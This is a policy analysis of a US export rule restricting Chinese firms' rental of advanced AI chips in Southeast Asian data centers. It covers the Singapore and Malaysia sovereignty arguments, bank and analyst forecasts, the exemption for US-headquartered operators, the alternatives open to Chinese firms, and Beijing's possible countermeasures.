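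The agreement may never apply. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, called it "null and void" in March, after the Supreme Court ruling. The Nation reported days later that Malaysia had received no formal notice from Washington and that the legal position was less clear than the minister had suggested. Malaysia has not obviously suffered from leaving it unratified, and its trade with the United States grew by 10.1 percent in the first four months of the year, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026).

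### Does either country have a duty to close the gap?

Singapore's ministers argue that they have no duty to enforce another country's export rules. Balakrishnan told Parliament that about 200 countries could each issue such rules and that Singapore was not legally obliged to enforce them all. It does enforce multilateral controls. The second trade minister, Tan See Leng, made the same point that day, but said only that Singapore did not "currently" have such obligations, according to Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls* (2025). Malaysia has taken a similar position on sanctions. In May 2024, its home minister told a visiting US Treasury official that Malaysia recognized only UN Security Council sanctions, according to The Star's *Malaysia only recognises sanctions imposed by UN Security Council, says Saifuddin* (2024).

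The legal argument that US chip controls do not bind Singapore and Malaysia is strong. A state is bound by the treaties it has joined, and UN members have agreed to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Council has not restricted AI chips, and the one agreement that would bind Malaysia is not in force. Neither country had a vote on the 12 million TPP limit.

There is also a practical argument against requiring Singapore to enforce US export controls, because China has export controls too. In October 2025, China announced a license requirement for some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, then suspended it the next month. If Singapore had a duty to enforce the US rules, it would be hard to explain why it had no duty to enforce the Chinese ones. Enforcing only the US rules would mean taking a side, and according to Mondaq in 2022, China could respond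 to the US controls with its law against foreign sanctions.

The United States does not accept a general duty of this kind either. The EAR forbid US companies to take part in certain foreign boycotts that the US government does not support, a rule written in response to the Arab League's boycott of Israel. Since 1996, the European Union has forbidden its companies to comply with certain US sanctions.

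Singapore and Malaysia have sometimes departed from their principle of enforcing only UN controls. Singapore restricted trade with Russia in 2022 without a Security Council decision. Under Malaysia's directive on AI chips, an official may refuse a permit because BIS has refused a license. These examples do not oblige either government to control rentals, but they show that both can act on controls outside the UN when they think it serves them, and that they have chosen not to do so for rentals.

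The sovereignty argument also does not give anyone a right to buy American chips. Wong accepts that Washington may attach conditions to its exports. According to The Standard's *Singapore invites US to inspect use of advanced AI chips* (2026), he said he wanted businesses in Singapore to comply with other countries' export controls, even though Singapore would not enforce them.

How far a condition can reach after the sale is more contentious. If a Malaysian operator imports B200s in December 2026 under a license that forbids large rentals to Chinese companies, it has agreed to the condition and Malaysia has little cause for complaint. Malaysia's case for leaving the matter to its own parliament is strongest if the operator bought the same chips in 2025 for general business, because BIS is then adding a condition to property the operator already owns, in a country whose law allows the rental.

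## What will the new US rule cost, and can Chinese firms get around it?

An operator in Johor that rents most of its chips to Chinese companies could lose much of its income in February 2027. Malaysia's economy would lose a far smaller share of its income, even on a pessimistic forecast. Chinese companies have several possible replacements for the rented chips, but none looks large enough in 2027. Chinese-made chips are the most promising in the long term, but the factories that make them already cannot meet demand. All the forecasts date from the rule's first weeks, when nobody outside BIS could tell how the agency would handle license applications.

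### What forecasters expect

The Malaysian bank CIMB published a forecast on November 19, the day the rule took effect. In its worst case, data center operations suffer a six-month disruption and developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. This would lower Malaysia's growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, The Straits Times reports. The economy grew 5.5 percent in the third quarter. In an economy of roughly RM2 trillion, the loss would be about RM4 billion, or a thirtieth of the value of the data center and cloud projects that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026.

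The loss is small partly because Malaysia imports the servers, which are the most expensive part of an AI data center. If a developer postpones a project, investment falls but so do imports, so GDP falls only by the amount of local spending on construction, electricity and staff.

CIMB's worst case assumes that developers postpone projects rather than cancel them, but some people in the industry expect worse. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen." This is one anonymous person's guess, and operators might never have used some of that capacity anyway.

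The French bank Natixis estimated that 32 percent of working data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has a Chinese link, according to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*. This base case uses known owners and tenants. The share is above 45 percent in Malaysia and Thailand and around 15 percent in Singapore. Natixis could not identify the tenants of almost a third of the region's capacity, and if they were all Chinese, the regional share would be 63 percent.

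*Maybank reviews portfolio as chip curbs hit data centres*, in The Business Times, gives analysts' estimates of 30 to 45 percent for Malaysia alone. Natixis's figure may be higher because it counts owners as well as tenants. Both estimates include ordinary data center capacity, which the rule does not restrict, so they probably overstate how much business needs a US license.

Other analysts expect delays. The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’* reports that Foo Zhiwei of Macquarie Capital predicts a "slowdown, not a halt." The Singapore bank DBS thinks investment could move to places with fewer regulatory hurdles. It estimates that the five countries that now need destination licenses have 7 to 9 percent of the world's working data center capacity. CGS International, a brokerage, believes developers could defer Singapore's next data centers, for which the government provisionally awarded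 200 megawatts in August. But Digital Realty, one of the four winners, says it has to choose among the customers interested in its 50 megawatts.

The rule has already affected shipments and loans. In late November, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a republished Financial Times story. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. An executive at a cloud provider complained that there was "no guidance on execution" and that nobody knew how to apply for a license.

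Some bankers for Aolani, the operator in ByteDance's Malaysian deal, stopped issuing about $500 million in credit, and ByteDance may drop the deal. Four loans worth a combined $7.8 billion face delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026). Bloomberg had not reported any cancellations.

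Operators have little room for licensing delays. Natixis cites a cost model by the data center firm American Compute, in which the owner of a B200 cluster bought mostly with debt must rent it out about 80 percent of the time to cover its monthly costs. On that model, a cluster that is otherwise fully rented loses money for the year if it sits empty for more than about two and a half months, so a three-month license application would be enough to cause a loss.

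The banks are in less danger because data centers make up only 3 to 5 percent of lending at Singapore's three biggest banks. Analysts expect them to lend less to the sector rather than get into trouble. Since 2023, data centers in Southeast Asia have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans, which several banks fund together, and Southeast Asian banks provided at least 31 percent of that. Maybank, Malaysia's largest bank, is reviewing its exposure, though the head of its investment bank still expects strong investment in 2027. On December 6, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, called the matter quite worrying but under control for now, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

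### Two operators in one building

US-headquartered companies do not need the new destination license. As a result, Ramkishen Rajan, a professor at the National University of Singapore, says in The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*, "two companies in the same building in Singapore could face quite different rules."

Suppose each company orders 500 B200s to serve a Singapore hospital. The local company's supplier has to apply to BIS and wait for a decision. The US-owned company's supplier can ship immediately and report the sale at the start of the next month. Even if BIS approves every application, the delay gives the hospital a reason to choose the US-owned company.

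Singtel, Singapore's largest telecom company, has a GPU rental business, RE:AI, that serves only Singapore. Its customers are mostly public agencies and researchers. It has installed 4 of its 6 megawatts and plans to add the rest from early 2027, probably with chips that need licenses. Singtel expects minimal impact and says it will work with the government to get any licenses it needs.

Serene Nah, Digital Realty's head for Asia-Pacific, said the US company might have a "better operating advantage." The advantage may be smaller than that suggests, because Digital Realty mainly rents out space to tenants, who usually bring their own servers. The exemption depends on where the company that receives or uses the chips is headquartered. A Singapore company that puts servers in Digital Realty's building would still need a license, while a US cloud company that rents space from the Singapore company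 Keppel would not. Keppel expects no significant impact because US cloud companies have taken most of its Singapore capacity. Equinix, another US landlord, says it does not directly provide computing power.

The exemption could still affect which tenants a landlord accepts. Nah said that at its new site, which Digital Realty expects to finish by 2029, the company might favor tenants that can import GPUs more easily. A Singapore startup could then find it harder to get space as well as chips.

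The best argument for the exemption is that BIS imposed the destination license to prevent diversion, and the main buyers in the region's known cases were not US-owned. BIS can also demand records from a US parent company. But the location of a company's headquarters is a crude guide to risk. Singtel's largest shareholder is Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, yet Singtel's suppliers must apply for a license, while the supplier of a new US company with no track record need not. A US headquarters doesn't guarantee good conduct either, since the largest US smuggling prosecution involves a co-founder of a California server maker. BIS could instead exempt vetted operators of any nationality.

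Natixis expects US cloud companies such as Google and Amazon to benefit as tenants move to them. But US private equity firms own four of Southeast Asia's ten largest operators, and all four are considering sales this year. Natixis thinks buyers will pay less for operators whose main tenants are Chinese. Bridge and DayOne, which together have 35 percent of capacity, are in a worse position because they depend on Chinese customers and cannot use the exemption.

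### Where could Chinese demand go?

Moving a large rental from Johor to another country, such as Finland, would not avoid the end-use license. But shipping chips to Finland doesn't require a destination license, so BIS would depend on the seller to find out about Chinese customers and apply for the end-use license.

There is some evidence of Chinese interest in other regions, but most of it predates the rule. In September, Alibaba announced its first cloud regions in Turkey, Finland and the Netherlands and expansions in several other countries, according to *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand* (Ma, 2026). Alibaba was seeking foreign customers for its cloud business, and since 2023 it has needed a license to put controlled chips in its own data centers abroad. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that the company warned on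 November 19 that the new rule could affect some of its overseas plans.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* reports that some Chinese firms have looked for capacity as far away as Europe. Projects outside Southeast Asia still face uncertainty, however. Natixis says that deals in Japan are under review and that the rule may cover ByteDance's data centers in Finland.

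The end-use control applies to operators at "non-U.S. data centers," according to Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), so it doesn't cover rentals inside the United States. This is the largest legal gap in the rule, but there is no public sign yet that Chinese firms are moving work there.

Chinese firms have reasons to hesitate. Oracle canceled its lease with Tencent after US officials raised concerns, although the lease did not need a license when the companies signed it. US courts could also reach the data and unfinished models that a customer keeps in a US data center. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that BIS could restrict these rentals too if the Act became law, so a five-year lease would be risky.

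**Rentals below the limit.** A data center can provide covered companies with up to 333 B200s without an end-use license, as long as those companies do not use most of its capacity. Replacing the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese firms rent would take nearly 1,600 such data centers, or fewer if BIS counts each Chinese customer separately. Malaysia has approved only 117 data centers of any kind. The sites also could not train a leading model together, because their combined capacity would then count toward the limit.

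**Chinese-made chips.** The rule does not restrict the use of Chinese chips, and the largest Chinese internet companies plan to buy more of them. Tencent is considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and computing to Chinese suppliers, according to Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives*, which cites Reuters. Tencent had planned to spend at least $4.2 billion on Nvidia chips in 2027, so the shift could exceed $2 billion. Alibaba plans to spend more on its own chip unit, T-Head, and ByteDance on chips it designs itself, while continuing to buy from Huawei and Cambricon. None of the three has settled on an amount, because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

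Chinese chip factories cannot keep up with demand, and SMIC, the country's leading foundry, has had trouble expanding. Chinese designers also face tighter US restrictions on production abroad. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, has suspended some of their advanced orders and is steering them toward much older manufacturing processes. Under the November rule, according to Holland & Knight, a foundry anywhere in the world now needs a license to transfer certain advanced chips unless BIS treats the chips' designer as approved or authorized.

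Tencent's and Alibaba's plans suggest that Chinese chips will not fill the gap in 2027. A source told Reuters that Tencent's total spending would probably fall next year, and Alibaba's chief executive said on November 19 that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data center capacity. If Chinese chips were easy to get, the companies could switch suppliers and keep their spending steady.

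**Licensed imports.** BIS still considers applications to sell H200s to companies in China, and Washington collects a 25 percent fee on the sales. But Beijing discouraged purchases, and Nvidia said in November that it was "no longer shipping" the H200 to China. Some in the industry hoped for a softer approach after Jensen Huang returned as Nvidia's chief executive later that month, but people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that they saw little sign of one. Imports could grow quickly if both governments changed their minds, since companies in China had already obtained licenses. US officials could not switch off the chips once they were in China.

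### Does the rule slow Chinese AI or help Chinese chipmakers?

Supporters of the rule argue that computing power limits what Chinese developers can build and that renting it let them get around that limit. The Institute for Progress was urging Washington to restrict foreign cloud access before the rule. Michael Lawler, the sponsor of the Remote Access Security Act, told Congress that cloud access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" export restrictions, Global News reports. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's press release *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would help protect America's lead in AI.

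The best evidence for their view comes from Chinese companies. On November 18, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models. Executives have little reason to exaggerate bad news to shareholders, though Lau may also have hoped to persuade officials in either country to help. His statement fits the warning that Moonshot's major releases could take twice as long without overseas chips. *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who say the rule will not curb the steady development of Chinese AI. They may be right about the long run, but Tencent's account of the next year is more credible.

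Huang has argued that the United States should keep selling chips to Chinese companies so that they stay dependent on American technology. They depend partly on Nvidia's software. According to Business Standard, most large Chinese technology companies still train their models with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Engineers who rent Nvidia chips in Johor keep writing CUDA code, which makes it harder for their employer to change suppliers. If the rule forces a company to rewrite that code for Huawei chips, the company has less reason to return to Nvidia when the rule changes. Lau predicted that all Chinese companies would eventually have to rely on Chinese chips.

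Nvidia has a large commercial interest in this argument. It booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, though that includes some sales in Taiwan and China. Tencent's budget plans support part of the argument. But Chinese companies were already moving toward domestic chips when they could rent Nvidia's freely, although renting may have slowed the move. DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027. In September, two months before the rule, Alibaba introduced a chip that its chief executive called the most powerful in China. Beijing's resistance to H200 purchases is further evidence of this shift.

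It is also unclear how much the rule can help Chinese chipmakers in the next year or two. They already cannot meet demand, so new orders from Tencent will add to their backlog before output rises. The extra money could help more later if it pays for new factories.

Another argument for allowing rentals is that the chips stay outside China, where the United States can monitor their use and cut it off. The February deadline shows that it can cut off use. Before November, however, it did little monitoring in practice, because neither BIS nor Malaysia collected records of operators' Chinese customers. License applications will now give BIS some records of them.

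BIS has not banned renting, so it could approve some rentals on condition that the operator reports what the customer does. Each approval would preserve some of the dependence that Huang values while giving a Chinese developer more computing power. Whether that is a good trade depends largely on how soon the AI competition will be decided. Someone who expects the next two or three years to be decisive should want few approvals, because there is fairly strong evidence that the rule will slow Chinese developers in 2027. The risk that the rule will speed up the growth of Chinese factories matters more if the competition lasts decades, but there is less evidence for it so far.

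### China's response

China's government condemned the rule on November 17 but did not announce a specific response. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said it ran counter to understandings between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He promised only "necessary" steps. The commerce ministry was more explicit, saying China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way," according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It also called for consultation, which left room for a settlement.

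China could make it legally risky for companies to comply with the US rule. Under rules the commerce ministry issued in 2021, it can order people not to comply with a foreign law that unjustifiably restricts Chinese companies' normal business with third countries. If someone obeys the foreign law anyway, a Chinese company that suffers a loss can sue in a Chinese court. ByteDance's rental of chips in Malaysia is business between a Chinese company and a third country, so the 2021 rules could plausibly apply.

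Suppose the ministry issued such an order, and an operator in Johor with a subsidiary in Shanghai failed to get a US license for its ByteDance contract. If the operator ended the contract in February, ByteDance could sue in China, and a court there might enforce a judgment against the subsidiary's assets. If it kept serving ByteDance, BIS could refuse it new chips. An operator with no business in China would have much less to fear from the Chinese order and would probably follow the US rule.

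Chinese banks could face a similar conflict. Natixis gives the example of 15 Chinese banks that pledged $18.9 billion, or 64 percent, of a loan to ByteDance for data centers in Southeast Asia. Lenders in the region are now asking for export-control clauses in their contracts. A Chinese bank that agreed to such a clause could end up enforcing the US rule against a Chinese borrower.
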